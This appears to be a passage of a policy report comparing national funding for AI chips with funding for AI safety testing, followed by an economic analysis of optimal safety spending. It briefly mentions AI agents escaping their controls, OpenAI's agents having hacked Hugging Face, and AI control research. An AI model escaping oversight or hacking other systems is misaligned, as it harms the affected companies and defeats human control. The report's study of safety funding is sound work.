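| Item | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| National AI Biosecurity Initiative | £165m | Using AI to detect biological threats, and developing medical countermeasures |
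| AI Security Institute | £120m | Testing AI models and researching their risks |
| National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability Centre | £70m | Using AI to find weaknesses in critical infrastructure |
| National Cyber Shield | £60m | Using AI to defend against cyberattacks |
| National Agentic Security Unit | £40m | Detecting and responding to AI agents that escape their intended controls |
| Cyber security for public services | £24m | Protecting hospitals, schools and local authorities |

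The security items add up to £479 million, but only the institute and the agentic unit deal mainly with how AI systems behave. Those two get £160 million, a third of the total. Most of the rest would pay for using AI to protect something else, such as a hospital network. That work is worthwhile if AI makes attacks easier, but it is more like ordinary cyber security and public health than the work of CAISI.

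Companies that the government tests are also helping to pay for some of these programmes. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised the new biosecurity laboratory up to £200 million in credits for using their models, while the government is putting in £100 million. The credits probably cost the companies less than their face value, since they are for the companies' own products. The credits also give the laboratory a reason to stay on good terms with the companies, which a fully public budget would avoid.

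### British chips and computing

In May 2023 the UK government published a semiconductor strategy worth up to £1 billion over ten years. UKTN's *The UK’s semiconductor strategy turned one this month* (2024) presents it as an attempt to follow much bigger programmes abroad. The strategy provides an average of at most £100 million a year, which is about 3% of Samsung's grant for its Texas factories.

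Newer plans provide more money, but mostly for computers. DSIT's *UK AI Hardware Plan* (2026) promises over £1.1 billion of public and private investment. Two-thirds of it, £750 million, is for a supercomputer that will combine several kinds of chip and serve researchers through the national AI Research Resource. The other items with stated amounts are £120 million for developing AI hardware, £80 million for skills, £18 million for hardware security and up to £150 million from the state-owned British Business Bank for a venture fund.

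The supercomputer is partly meant to support chip companies. The government has set aside £400 million of the supercomputer's budget for specialised chips, including a £150 million "advance market commitment", which is a promise to buy a new product if a company can make one that meets the specification. The government pays nothing if the design fails, and the company can show investors that it has a customer waiting. The University of Bristol's *UK Sovereign AI* names two British firms, Fractile and OLIX, that could benefit. The American programme instead pays companies to build factories, regardless of who buys the chips.

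A second £750 million will pay for a national supercomputer in Edinburgh. Like the Energy Department's machines, it will serve many kinds of science besides AI. The state's £500 million Sovereign AI Fund invests in British AI companies and received another £60 million in the October Budget. *UK AI cyber defence gets £130m in the Chancellor’s £600m+ package* (Stan, 2026) lists only one chip project from that Budget, an £18 million academy for chip design. The same Budget gave the AI Security Institute almost seven times as much.

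AI research has its own budget. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public funder of British research, has committed £1.6 billion directly to AI from 2026 to 2030, according to the UK government's *Bold bet on AI to keep UK at forefront of science*. That averages £400 million a year, out of a total annual UKRI budget of more than £9 billion. UKRI also funds AI work through its other programmes, so its total spending on AI is higher. Some of the £1.6 billion pays for work that UKRI carries out for DSIT, so the figure may overlap with spending on the computing projects.

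### Why Britain's ratio is so much lower

Britain budgets an average of £100 million a year for its chip strategy and £60 million for its AI testing institute, a ratio of 1.7 to 1. The comparable American ratio is 1,050 to 1.

| Chip spending per year | Testing body per year | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| American ($10.5bn) | CAISI ($10m) | 1,050 to 1 |
| American ($10.5bn) | UK institute ($80m) | 130 to 1 |
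| British ($134m) | CAISI ($10m) | 13 to 1 |
| British ($134m) | UK institute ($80m) | 1.7 to 1 |

Chip spending accounts for most of the difference between the American and British ratios of chip funding to testing funding. The United States spends almost 80 times as much as Britain on chips, while Britain's testing budget is eight times America's. The American ratio would fall to 130 to 1 if CAISI had the British institute's budget, and to 13 to 1 if the United States instead had Britain's chip budget.

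Britain has chosen not to compete for the most expensive chip factories. The minister responsible for the hardware plan wrote in its foreword that "We will not seek to replicate every part of global supply chains". The country's strengths are in specialised materials and chip design, especially at Arm, which licenses its designs to other companies. Design needs engineers, software and prototypes, which cost far less than a leading-edge factory. The low ratio partly reflects a decision to buy advanced chips from abroad, and subsidising a large factory could push it far above 1.7 even if the AI Security Institute's funding stayed the same.

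Other ways of counting British chip spending don't change the comparison much. The AI Hardware Plan has no overall time period, but if the government spent the £1.1 billion over four years, the ratio would be almost 5 to 1. Leaving out the supercomputer would lower it to about 1.5 to 1.

Comparing safety funding with research funding, instead of chip funding, shows how much the institute's own budget matters. UKRI's £400 million a year for AI is less than seven times the institute's £60 million. In the United States, NSF's $890 million in FY2025 was 89 times CAISI's limit. Most of this difference comes from Britain's larger testing body, since UKRI's AI budget, at about $540 million, isn't drastically smaller than NSF's. Neither research figure covers all government spending on AI research, but unlike the chip figures, they don't include huge factory subsidies that would dominate the comparison.

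The government also treated AI safety as a field in which Britain could lead. It hosted the first international AI safety summit in November 2023, and HM Treasury justified the latest increase by saying it would keep the country "at the forefront" of understanding AI's capabilities and risks. A country with few of the largest AI companies can gain influence over them by becoming good at testing their models, so a testing institute can appeal even to ministers who care mainly about Britain's standing abroad.

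### Canada

Canada is easier to compare because it funded computing and safety in the same decision, a C$2.4 billion AI package that the Prime Minister of Canada (2024) announced in April 2024. The breakdown comes from ISED, the federal department for innovation and industry.

| Purpose | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Computing for researchers and companies | C$2,000m | 83% |
| Start-ups and adoption of AI, through regional agencies | C$200m | 8% |
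| Helping smaller companies build and use AI | C$100m | 4% |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | C$50m | 2% |
| Support for workers whom AI may affect | C$50m | 2% |

The government budgeted both the computing money and the safety money over five years, so the 40 to 1 ratio between them needs no adjustment for time or currency. The ratio also doesn't depend on how much of a chip factory counts as AI spending. The safety institute's budget is about US$7 million a year, which is three-quarters of CAISI's limit, although the country's economy is less than a tenth the size of the American one.

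Canada's ratio of 40 to 1 is higher than the American one because Canada decided to pay for computing on a large scale and the United States didn't, so it doesn't necessarily mean that Canada neglects safety more. The American pilot of a national AI computing resource received only three times CAISI's limit in FY2026, but a full version would cost about 40 times that limit, at the more than $400 million a year that its planners estimated. Large computers are expensive in any country, but their price doesn't explain why a safety institute should get C$10 million a year.

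Canada's next AI strategy, released in June 2026, contained C$2.3 billion in spending (Riehl, 2026, *Canada's AI strategy contains $2.3 billion in spending*). Safety spending is harder to separate from other research spending this time. McLauchlan (2026), in *National AI institutes get funding and talent boost from AI strategy*, reported that over C$200 million would go to the safety institute and three research institutes, Mila, Amii and the Vector Institute. Even if the safety institute received all C$200 million, that would be only about 9% of the strategy's spending. The research institutes also do some safety work, so the safety institute's budget alone would understate Canada's spending on safety.

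### The European Union

The European Union's chip figures combine money from EU institutions, national governments and companies. The first European Chips Act, which took effect in 2023, aimed to mobilise €43 billion by 2030, but only about €3.3 billion of that was to come from the EU's own budget. AENEAS's *Chips Act 2.0* (2026) credits the law with helping to mobilise more than €52 billion. That figure includes private investment, so it is not directly comparable to the $52.7 billion of American CHIPS money, which is all public.

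In the EU, national governments provide most of the large subsidies. They need the European Commission's permission, because EU law restricts state aid that could distort competition. In August 2024 the Commission allowed Germany to give €5 billion to a factory in Dresden led by TSMC. This grant is larger than the EU budget's whole contribution to the first Chips Act. Counting only the EU budget therefore makes European chip support look much smaller than it is, and a full total would have to include every member state's awards.

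The European Commission proposed a replacement law on 3 June 2026. Its *Proposal for the Chips Act 2.0* (2026) aims to support advanced chip production and make the EU less dependent on other countries. The European Parliament and national governments still have to approve it. Science|Business' *Chips Act 2.0 hits right notes* reported that the Commission had not indicated a budget because the EU's spending for 2028 to 2034 was still being negotiated. DIGITALEUROPE (2026), a lobby group for technology companies, wants at least €20 billion for chips over those seven years, or about €2.9 billion a year, but no government has committed the money.

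The EU also funds "AI factories", which despite the name don't make chips but are centres where researchers and companies can train AI models on supercomputers. The Commission expected EU and national investment in supercomputing and AI factories to reach €10 billion between 2021 and 2027. In February 2025 it announced a further €20 billion fund for "gigafactories", much larger sites with about 100,000 advanced AI chips each. That sum depends on companies investing alongside governments, so it isn't a public-spending figure either and is not in the table.

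The EU's closest counterpart to CAISI is the AI Office, which supervises providers of general-purpose AI models under the AI Act. It had more than 125 staff in 2025, compared with 93 posts for all of NIST's AI work in FY2026. But the office also promotes AI research and its use in industry, and only one of its units was dedicated to safety. The office is part of a Commission department, which pays its staff out of general administrative funds, so its headcount is easier to compare than its budget.

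One contract gives a better idea of what the EU spends on testing alone. In 2025 the Commission sought bids for about €9 million of outside technical work on the risks of general-purpose AI, including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. That is close to CAISI's annual limit, although it excludes the salaries of the Commission officials who use the results. The AI Office can also require companies to assess and reduce serious risks from their most capable models. Companies bear much of the cost of that work, and their share doesn't appear in any public budget.

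### Japan and South Korea

In November 2024 the Japanese government announced more than ¥10 trillion, about $65 billion, of support for chips and AI by FY2030. It planned to provide roughly ¥6 trillion through subsidies and research contracts and the rest through investments and loan guarantees. The plan averages around $10 billion a year, about the same as the American CHIPS money, though Japan's economy is much smaller. A major beneficiary is Rapidus, a company founded in 2022 to make leading-edge chips in Hokkaido.

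Japan's plan covers both chips and AI, so entering its full figure in both columns of the table would count the same money twice. Putting it all under chips overstates chip support by the amount Japan spends on AI models and computing. The investments may also earn money back, as the American government's shares in Intel may.

South Korea's programme relies heavily on loans. UKTN reported a $19 billion package in May 2024, and the government raised it to 33 trillion won, about $23 billion, in April 2025. Cheap loans from a state bank made up about two-thirds of the original package, or roughly $12 billion, and the government expects to get most of that back. The American programme has $6 billion in budget authority for up to $75 billion in loans. At that rate, South Korea's loans would cost it about $1 billion, and the original package would be worth about $8 billion in American budget terms,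 less than half of the reported $19 billion.

President Lee Jae-myung separately proposed 10.1 trillion won for AI in 2026, about $7 billion. The proposal included buying AI chips, training specialists and spreading AI through industry, so it is broader than the American figure for AI research.

Japan and South Korea both opened AI safety institutes in 2024. Japan's belongs to the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body that also works on cyber security, and South Korea's is part of the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a large state laboratory. The host provides offices, administrators and perhaps computers, which can save money but also hides part of the safety institute's cost in the host's budget.

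South Korea planned for about 30 people at its institute, which would cost roughly $14 million a year at the $470,000 a post implied by CAISI's budget request. The true figure could be well below that because salaries are lower in South Korea, or above it if the institute buys a lot of computing. Any plausible budget would be a very small fraction of the chip package, even after allowing for the loans.

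### China

China has supported its chip industry through a national investment fund since 2014. The first phase raised about 139 billion yuan and the second, in 2019, about 204 billion. The third began in May 2024 with 344 billion yuan, or $47.5 billion, from the finance ministry, state-owned banks and other state investors. The three phases total about $95 billion at the 2024 exchange rate.

China's fund buys shares in chip companies, so it resembles the US government's stake in Intel more than the original American grants. The fund can lose its capital, recover it or make a profit. Chinese chip companies also receive support from local government funds, tax breaks and cheap credit. The Stack's *UK needs to turn rhetoric into action on semiconductor sector* puts support in the United States and China at more than $110 billion, but does not make clear whether this is a combined total or an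 amount for each.

Safety spending is much harder to find. In February 2025 Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association as a counterpart to other countries' safety institutes. It is a network of existing universities, laboratories and government-linked research bodies, so its members employ most of the people and own most of the equipment. If an official budget for the association appeared, it would probably cover coordination but not its members' research.

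Chinese regulators also require companies to assess many generative AI services before releasing them to the public. The tests cover discrimination, privacy and whether a system produces political content that the government forbids. A budget for this oversight would include money for censorship, which neither CAISI nor the British institute is responsible for enforcing, and would leave out what companies spend on their own tests. Chinese researchers also study dangerous capabilities and loss of control, but no published figure separates spending on that work from other spending.

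## Why do chips receive so much more?

Factories cost far more than tests, but that doesn't explain why Congress funded chips for five years at once while it decides CAISI's funding every year. Timing is part of the reason. By the summer of 2022, lawmakers had been debating the chip supply for more than two years, and a chip programme was already in law and lacked only money. No such programme existed for AI testing. OpenAI released ChatGPT almost four months after President Biden signed the CHIPS and Science Act, and his administration announced CAISI a year after that.

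### From the defence bill to the CHIPS money

In 2019 and 2020, several bills in Congress proposed federal help for chip factories, and lawmakers put parts of them into the defence policy act for FY2021. Both parties wanted more chips made at home, but more than a year later the programmes still existed only "on paper", according to *The CHIPS for America Act*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS. The Senate had put the money for them into a broader bill on competition with China. In January 2022 no House bill included that money, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductors, CHIPS for America, and Appropriations*.

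A chip shortage had also made the problem visible. Early in the pandemic, carmakers expected sales to fall and cancelled chip orders. Consumer electronics companies took up the spare capacity, so when carmakers ordered again, they couldn't get enough chips and had to cut production. Sargent and colleagues list this among the concerns behind the law, along with dependence on Taiwan and its neighbours. Only TSMC and Samsung could make the most advanced logic chips, and neither made them in the United States. China was talking more openly about taking Taiwan, by force if necessary. The Defense Department had relied on a single factory operator for its secure, leading-edge chips for over a decade. Lawmakers also worried about China's subsidies, which came to roughly $150 billion by early 2023, and wanted to keep some of the best-paid jobs in American manufacturing.

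Congress finally approved the money in July 2022, using a bill that had begun as the yearly budget for the legislative branch. The official title of *Public Law 117–167* (2022) still describes it that way. The Senate Commerce Committee called the $52.7 billion "emergency supplemental appropriations". In section 102 of the law, Congress kept the cost outside the appropriations committees' ceilings and off the "pay-as-you-go" scorecards, running tallies that can trigger automatic cuts when new laws add to the deficit. It also exempted the chip funds from another kind of automatic cut.

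| | Chip programme | CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Length of funding | Five years in one law | One year at a time |
| Where the amount appears | The statute | The explanatory statement |
| Rivals for the money | None under the yearly ceiling | NASA, the FBI, the weather service and the rest of the bill |
| If the yearly bill is late | The total stays the same | Last year's level usually continues |

Congress kept some control over the chip money through the yearly spending bills. It could change how each instalment was divided among accounts and projects, and the president could allocate the money only once that year's Commerce bill had become law, so a late bill could delay a new instalment. But if lawmakers assigned less than the full amount, the president allocated the rest, so the appropriations committees couldn't shrink the total just by assigning less.

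The Commerce Department could also spend up to 2% of its chip money on salaries, administration and oversight. That is $1 billion over five years, or an average of $200 million a year, which is 20 times CAISI's limit. Congress set aside $5 million a year of this money for the department's inspector general to oversee the spending, which is half of what CAISI may receive for all its work.

Within the yearly bill, an activity with its own income has an advantage. Axios' *House GOP releases Commerce Justice Science bill* (2025) describes an early House version of the FY2026 bill that would have cut NSF by $2.1 billion but given the Justice Department's Antitrust Division another $77 million. That increase was larger than NIST's whole AI budget line. Fees from companies planning mergers offset the division's costs, so it could grow without taking as much money from other agencies in the bill.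 CAISI tests models under voluntary agreements and has no comparable income.

### What happened to the science half of the law

The CHIPS and Science Act offers a fairly direct test of how much the funding route matters. Congress passed the chip and science halves on the same day, and supporters justified both as a way to compete with China. But Congress appropriated the chip money and only authorized the science money. UC Federal Governmental Relations' *CHIPS and Science Act Summary* (2022), a University of California briefing written before the bill became law, warned that researchers would have to "urge the administration and Congress" to provide the science money in later budgets.

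The law's AI safety provisions were in its science half. Section 10232 directs NIST to expand its scientific staff and research facilities for AI, support standards for "safe and trustworthy" systems, and create a framework for managing AI's risks. It also lets NIST set up test beds to study how AI systems fail and how attackers can exploit them. NIST's *AI Congressional Mandates, Executive Orders and Actions* lists the law, and NIST published the risk framework five months after the law passed. But Congress didn't authorize a specific sum for this work. The law sets funding targets for NIST's laboratories as a whole, so even full funding wouldn't have guaranteed more for AI testing.

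Congress missed the targets from the start. For FY2023, it had authorized $22.4 billion for NSF, NIST and the Energy Department's Office of Science combined but provided $19.6 billion, a shortfall of $2.7 billion, or 12%, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *CHIPS and Science Funding Update*. The group's later update, *CHIPS and Science Funding Gaps Continues to Stifle Scientific Competitiveness*, put the gap at over $8 billion after Congress finished the FY2024 bills. The combined target rose by $2 billion in FY2025, but Congress mostly repeated the previous year's budgets, so the gap that year was probably about $10 billion.

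NSF accounts for most of it. The table shows targets, in billions of dollars, from the Congressional Research Service's *The National Science Foundation (NSF)* (2026).

| Fiscal year | Authorized | Provided | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 11.9 | 9.9 | 2.0 (17%) |
| 2024 | 15.6 | 9.1 | 6.6 (42%) |
| 2025 | 16.7 | 9.1 | 7.6 (46%) |
| 2026 | 17.8 | 8.8 | 9.1 (51%) |
| Total | 62.1 | 36.7 | 25.3 (41%) |

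Over four years NSF received about $25 billion less than the law authorized, almost half as much as the CHIPS money. Even the FY2025 figure is slightly too high, because it includes $234 million for research facilities that President Trump later cancelled. Congress had labelled that money emergency spending, and he didn't agree that it was an emergency.

NIST exceeded its funding target by $103 million in FY2023 only because its total included $395 million for local projects. Without them, it was $292 million short. In FY2026 its laboratories, which do the AI work, had $844 million, 30% less than their target of $1,199 million. For FY2027 the target is $1,283 million, and both the president and the House committee propose less than $730 million.

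Analysts mostly blame the yearly budget process. *CHIPS and Science* (Hourihan, 2023), a budget analysis for the Federation of American Scientists, contrasts the mandatory funding for chips with the yearly discretionary funding for other technologies. Hourihan told FedScoop that spending caps from the 2023 deal to raise the debt limit explained why President Biden's FY2025 request was about $8.5 billion short of the targets. The caps can't fully explain the shortfalls, since they covered only FY2024 and FY2025 and Congress missed the targets before and after those years. It had also missed the targets it set for NSF in laws passed in 2002, 2007 and 2010. After inflation, NSF's FY2025 budget was only $195 million higher than its FY2003 budget.

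A shortage of good projects doesn't explain the gap either. Hourihan reports that in FY2021 NSF rejected more than 4,000 proposals, worth $4.1 billion, that reviewers had rated "Very Good" or better.

Brookings' *The bold vision of the CHIPS and Science Act isn’t getting* (2023) concludes that Congress should give critical technologies mandatory funding, as it did for chips. That would probably have protected the science money. But mandatory funding doesn't fully explain the gap, because Congress chose which programs received it. Lawmakers were willing to exempt $52.7 billion for chips from their own rules, but not to do the same for research. There is also little reason to think they singled out AI safety, since funding for quantum physics, science teaching and fusion energy fell short too.

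### Local projects in NIST's budget

While its laboratories were missing their targets, NIST's main research account rose from $857 million in FY2025 to $1,249 million in FY2026. Gates and Szakal show that all of the growth went to congressionally directed projects, which rose from nothing to $405.3 million. That is about 40 times CAISI's ceiling. Funding for the laboratories fell by $13.3 million. A separate NIST account held another $257.9 million for local construction.

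Congress could have kept the laboratories' funding flat with about 3% of the $405.3 million. The administration now wants an increase for CAISI equal to about 4% of that sum.

These numbers don't prove that local projects took money from the laboratories. Without the projects, Congress might have shrunk the whole account or moved the money to NASA. The Federation of American Scientists does make that claim for FY2024, saying that local projects "in practice" meant nearly $100 million less for NIST's core laboratory work. The House bill for FY2027 repeats the pattern on a smaller scale.

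A local project has a political advantage because the member of Congress who asked for it can name the university or town that will benefit. CAISI's work doesn't benefit any one district in particular. If its evaluators find a dangerous flaw and the developer fixes it, everyone the flaw might have harmed is slightly better off, but few of them will ever hear about it.

### Who gains from factories and who gains from testing

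The same reasoning helps explain the chip subsidies. At the beginning of 2022, six companies ran 20 chip factories in the United States. So few companies can organise easily, and each could expect to gain hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. Intel later said its projects in Arizona, Ohio, New Mexico and Oregon would create 30,000 manufacturing and construction jobs. Senators from those states could support the programme because it would bring jobs to their voters, regardless of their views on Taiwan.

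Support for testing is broader but weaker than support for chip funding. None of the groups that asked appropriators for more CAISI money in 2026 stood to gain anything like a factory grant. Most of the benefit would go to the public, and few people vote based on a measurement agency's budget.

This explanation is inferred from who stood to gain, and it doesn't show that any lawmaker would have voted differently without a factory in their state. It also doesn't easily explain why regional programmes in the science half of the law fell short of their funding targets, since Congress designed them to spread money around the country. By May 2023 the largest of them, the Regional Technology and Innovation Hubs, had received $500 million, or 5%, of its authorized $10 billion, and the share was the same a year later. The Manufacturing Extension Partnership has centres in all 50 states, yet it received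 $175 million in FY2026 against a target of $550 million.

One difference is that nobody knew in 2022 where the hubs would be. The Commerce Department didn't name the first 31 until October 2023, after receiving nearly 400 applications. Samsung and GlobalFoundries, by contrast, had already announced factories in Texas and New York, so they could tell particular lawmakers what their states would gain or lose. The manufacturing centres also had known locations, but they had little new to offer. Their local support persuaded Congress to keep them when the White House tried to close them, but not to triple their budget.

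The factories also got more publicity. Goetzel writes in *The Untold Story of the CHIPS and Science Act* that much of the coverage focused on the money for companies such as TSMC, Samsung and Intel. He helped run NSF's regional programme, so he had reason to want more attention for the Act's science programmes.

### Safety, security and China

Members of both parties voted for the 2022 law that directed NIST to promote "safe and trustworthy" AI, but partisan disagreement over the word "safety" became much clearer after President Trump returned to office. Vice President JD Vance told an international AI summit in Paris in February 2025 that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. A few months later, Commerce Secretary Lutnick removed "Safety" from CAISI's name and complained that officials had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation.

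The budget request also uses the new language, promising American "dominance" in AI. In the presentation by Gates and Szakal, the word "safety" appears only in reference to $2.6 million of "life safety" work on NIST's buildings. The planned tests are still largely what a safety institute would do, such as checking whether a model helps someone make a chemical weapon.

Party disagreement explains CAISI's change of name better than it explains its funding. Congress set the centre's $10 million limit in March 2024, when Biden was president, Democrats controlled the Senate and the centre was still called the AI Safety Institute. A Republican Congress kept the limit for FY2026, after the name changed. The House Science Committee then voted unanimously to authorize twice as much. Britain's Labour government also dropped "Safety" from its institute's name in 2025, replacing it with "Security", but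 it spends much more on testing than the US has under either party.

The White House asked to more than double CAISI's budget after the change in emphasis to security and China. The new emphasis may have persuaded it, but AI models also became much more capable in the meantime, which would be a reason to request more money under any name. Appropriators haven't yet raised CAISI's limit. In FY2026 they left it unchanged but raised the budget of the export-control bureau, which has long presented its work as national security.

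## Is too little spent on AI safety?

Whether a government spends too little on AI safety depends on what more money would buy and whether someone else would have paid for it anyway. The economic case for public spending is that companies alone would fund less safety work than the public needs.

### Why companies would buy too little

Once NIST publishes a method for measuring whether a model helps people make weapons, any laboratory can use it without leaving less for the others. Economists call such a method a public good. A company that developed the method itself would pay the whole cost and share the benefit with its rivals, so each company has a reason to wait for another to pay.

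Most of the harm from a dangerous model would also fall on people outside the company. Suppose $50 million of testing would prevent $200 million of expected harm, but only $20 million of that harm would fall on the company, through lawsuits and lost customers. The testing would be worthwhile for society, but the company would lose $30 million by paying for it. Bankruptcy limits the company's losses further, because a company worth $100 billion can't pay for a trillion-dollar disaster. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) proposes making AI companies carry insurance against catastrophes, so that insurers would demand minimum precautions. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones describes the effects of AI companies' decisions on outsiders as "huge externalities" and asks whether a tax on AI chips should fund safety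 research.

Competition can widen the gap, since a company that delays a release for more tests may lose customers to one that doesn't. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises several models of such races. In one, by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, splitting an industry among more companies shifts its resources from safety to speed. In another, by Fudenberg and Koh, two companies find it harder to hold back when they can't see each other's capabilities. If that is right, trusted public measurements could slow a race even when they find no flaws. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that falling behind led players in a two-player game to develop AI less safely, though a simplified game is weak evidence about how companies with billions of dollars at stake behave.

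Competition can also increase safety spending. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one AI developer that sells access to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use a chatbot. If the chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice, the agency's reputation suffers. Competition generally makes the agencies spend more on safety than would maximise their combined profits, because a safer chatbot lowers an agency's costs and helps it take business from rivals. The developer may still spend too little, because its fees can't capture the full value of a safer chatbot. The analysis covers everyday errors but leaves out catastrophes, where customers can't learn from repeated failures and switch to a safer supplier.

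### What philanthropies and companies already spend

Private donors spend far more on AI safety than CAISI does. The table, in millions of dollars, uses Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a guide for people seeking grants.

| Funder | 2025 | 2026, expected |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
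| Astralis Foundation | – | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 |
| Seven smaller funders | 32 | 138 |
| Total | 566 | 1,852 |

The 2026 total is about 185 times CAISI's $10 million limit and 34 times NIST's $55 million minimum for AI. Spending on this scale is also recent. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* cites an estimate that the effective altruism movement, which tries to do as much good as possible with its donations, spent about $40 million on AI safety in 2019.

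The totals are rough because many entries are estimates, some funders give money to each other, and some commitments will be spent over several years. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) describes more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. Coefficient's own count for 2025 is $351 million, lower than Manifund's because it covers a narrower set of grants. The OpenAI Foundation's $250 million is especially uncertain. In June it said it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience", a category that includes defences against biological threats and cyberattacks, but by November it hadn't published a list of recipients.

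AI companies also pay for safety work by their own staff, but outsiders can rarely tell how much. Anthropic estimated that safety took about 6% of its computing for AI research and development in one week of July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). For a company that spent a hypothetical $10 billion a year on research computing, 6% would be $600 million. Anthropic cautioned that the percentage doesn't measure total effort, because safety research usually needs less computing than training a new model, according to IT之家's Chinese technology report *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026).

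With this much private money available, lack of funds may no longer be the main constraint on AI safety research. Coefficient Giving says its own main constraint is staff time. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post for the same organisation, reports that dozens of philanthropists hope to spend tens of billions of dollars over several years but have very few advisers to find and check projects. If governments spent more on general safety research, they could therefore end up competing for the same people.

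The case is different for work that private funders can't easily replace. A philanthropy can pay scientists to develop a test, but it can't make the test an official standard or give the scientists access to secret information about weapons. Private funding may also be less stable than it looks. Coefficient's chief executive expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, but only if Anthropic and OpenAI sell shares to the public. The Next Web warns that money for independent scrutiny of AI companies increasingly depends on those companies' market value. A fall in AI share prices could shrink the budgets of the people checking the companies just as the companies came under pressure to cut costs.

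### Can the public trust what companies pay for?

In November 2026 the private evaluator METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the company removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information could help other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose the redactions, but readers can't check most of the reasoning.

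The redactions show that outside evaluators can depend on a company for access even when it doesn't control their conclusions. They don't show that METR's conclusions are wrong, and a government evaluator would also have to protect trade secrets. Redwood Research can depend on companies for access too. Coefficient Giving provides much of its money, but OpenAI brought it in to help investigate how OpenAI's agents had hacked the AI company Hugging Face. CAISI has the same weakness because it tests companies' models under voluntary agreements. A bigger budget would let it run more tests but wouldn't give it any right of access.

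Companies' measurements of themselves warrant more caution. Anthropic estimated that its AI, Claude, led about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, but it relied on Claude to study how staff did the work and on another copy of Claude to grade the results. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* promises that the company will bring in evaluators from several outside organisations and give them access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. This would help most if the evaluators could also publish their findings.

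Some donors try to avoid conflicts of interest. Astralis takes no money from major AI companies or their staff. By default, Coefficient gives away its shares in the AI safety businesses it invests in, so that it doesn't profit from the policies it supports. These precautions don't let outsiders check a company's test results, which requires a published method and access to the model. Governments can fund the development of methods without any company's permission.

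### When should a government stop spending?

The usual economic rule is to keep spending until the last dollar reduces expected harm by one dollar. Expected harm is the damage an event would cause multiplied by its probability. Suppose the first $10 million spent on testing prevents $50 million of expected harm, the next $10 million prevents $12 million and a third $10 million prevents $5 million. Under this rule, the government should stop at $20 million. Spending the full $30 million would still look worthwhile because it prevents $67 million of expected harm in total, but the last $10 million would prevent only half of what it cost.

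In computer security, Gordon and Loeb showed in 2002 that, under fairly broad assumptions, a company should never spend more than about 37% of the loss it expects without protection. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies their result to the control of AI agents. If the expected loss were $1 billion a year, a company should spend at most about $370 million, and the right amount could be far lower. But nobody knows the expected loss from a rare disaster.

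Whether safety testing is worth its cost depends heavily on the probabilities. Suppose $100 million of testing cuts the chance of a disaster that would kill one million people by one in 100,000. That saves ten lives on average. When American agencies assess safety rules, they value a life at about $10 million, based on what people will pay to avoid small risks. For example, someone who would pay $100 to avoid a one-in-100,000 chance of death implies that value. Saving ten lives is then worth $100 million, so the testing breaks even.

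At the same values, CAISI's $10 million would break even if it cut the chance of the disaster by one in a million, and the requested $27 million would break even at 2.7 in a million. Nobody can tell whether CAISI meets these targets, though they sound easy.

A government can measure the effect of seat belts because car crashes happen every day, but it has no such record for a disaster that has never happened. Even if the yearly chance of a disaster were one in 1,000 and testing lowered it by one in 100,000, reliably detecting the difference would take roughly 160 million years of observations with testing and as many without it.

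Analysts can instead break the problem into steps and guess the probability of each. Suppose there is a one-in-1,000 chance that a model would help someone cause the disaster, a one-in-ten chance that the evaluators find the danger in time, and a one-in-ten chance that the developer's fix works and the attacker doesn't switch to another model. Multiplying these gives one in 100,000. If any one guess is ten times too high, the result is also ten times too high, and the $100 million buys only $10 million of benefit.

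Testing could even make things worse if a falsely reassuring result encourages a company to release a model it would otherwise have held back. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023), in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, warn that tests can sometimes reveal dangerous abilities but can't reliably rule them out, because a model that fails at a task may succeed with slightly different tools or extra training.

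Expert surveys estimate the risk from AI, but even a perfect estimate wouldn't show how much of that risk another $100 million would remove. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers, whose median estimate of the existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question.

### Jones's estimate

Jones asks how much a society should spend to reduce the chance that AI kills everyone. He starts with Covid-19, when the United States lost almost 4% of a year's gross domestic product (GDP) as people limited their activity to avoid a disease with a death rate of about 0.3%. If AI carries a 1% risk of death and a life is worth $10 million, removing that risk is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per person of about $85,000.

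His model makes a society choose between consuming its income and spending some of it on safety for a period of, say, ten years. At the end of the period the disaster either happens once or never happens. The remaining risk after spending x per person is

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αNx)

Here δ₀ is the risk with no spending, φ is the share of it that money could ever remove, N is the number of people and α measures how well the money works. The exponential term makes each additional dollar less useful than the one before. The best level of spending then satisfies a simple equation:

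share of income spent on safety ÷ share consumed = effectiveness × remaining risk × value of life

Jones calculates the share of income worth spending by multiplying the effectiveness of spending (the percentage fall in the risk from a 1% increase in spending) by the risk and by the value of life in years of consumption. Deliberately low values would justify spending 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8% of income.

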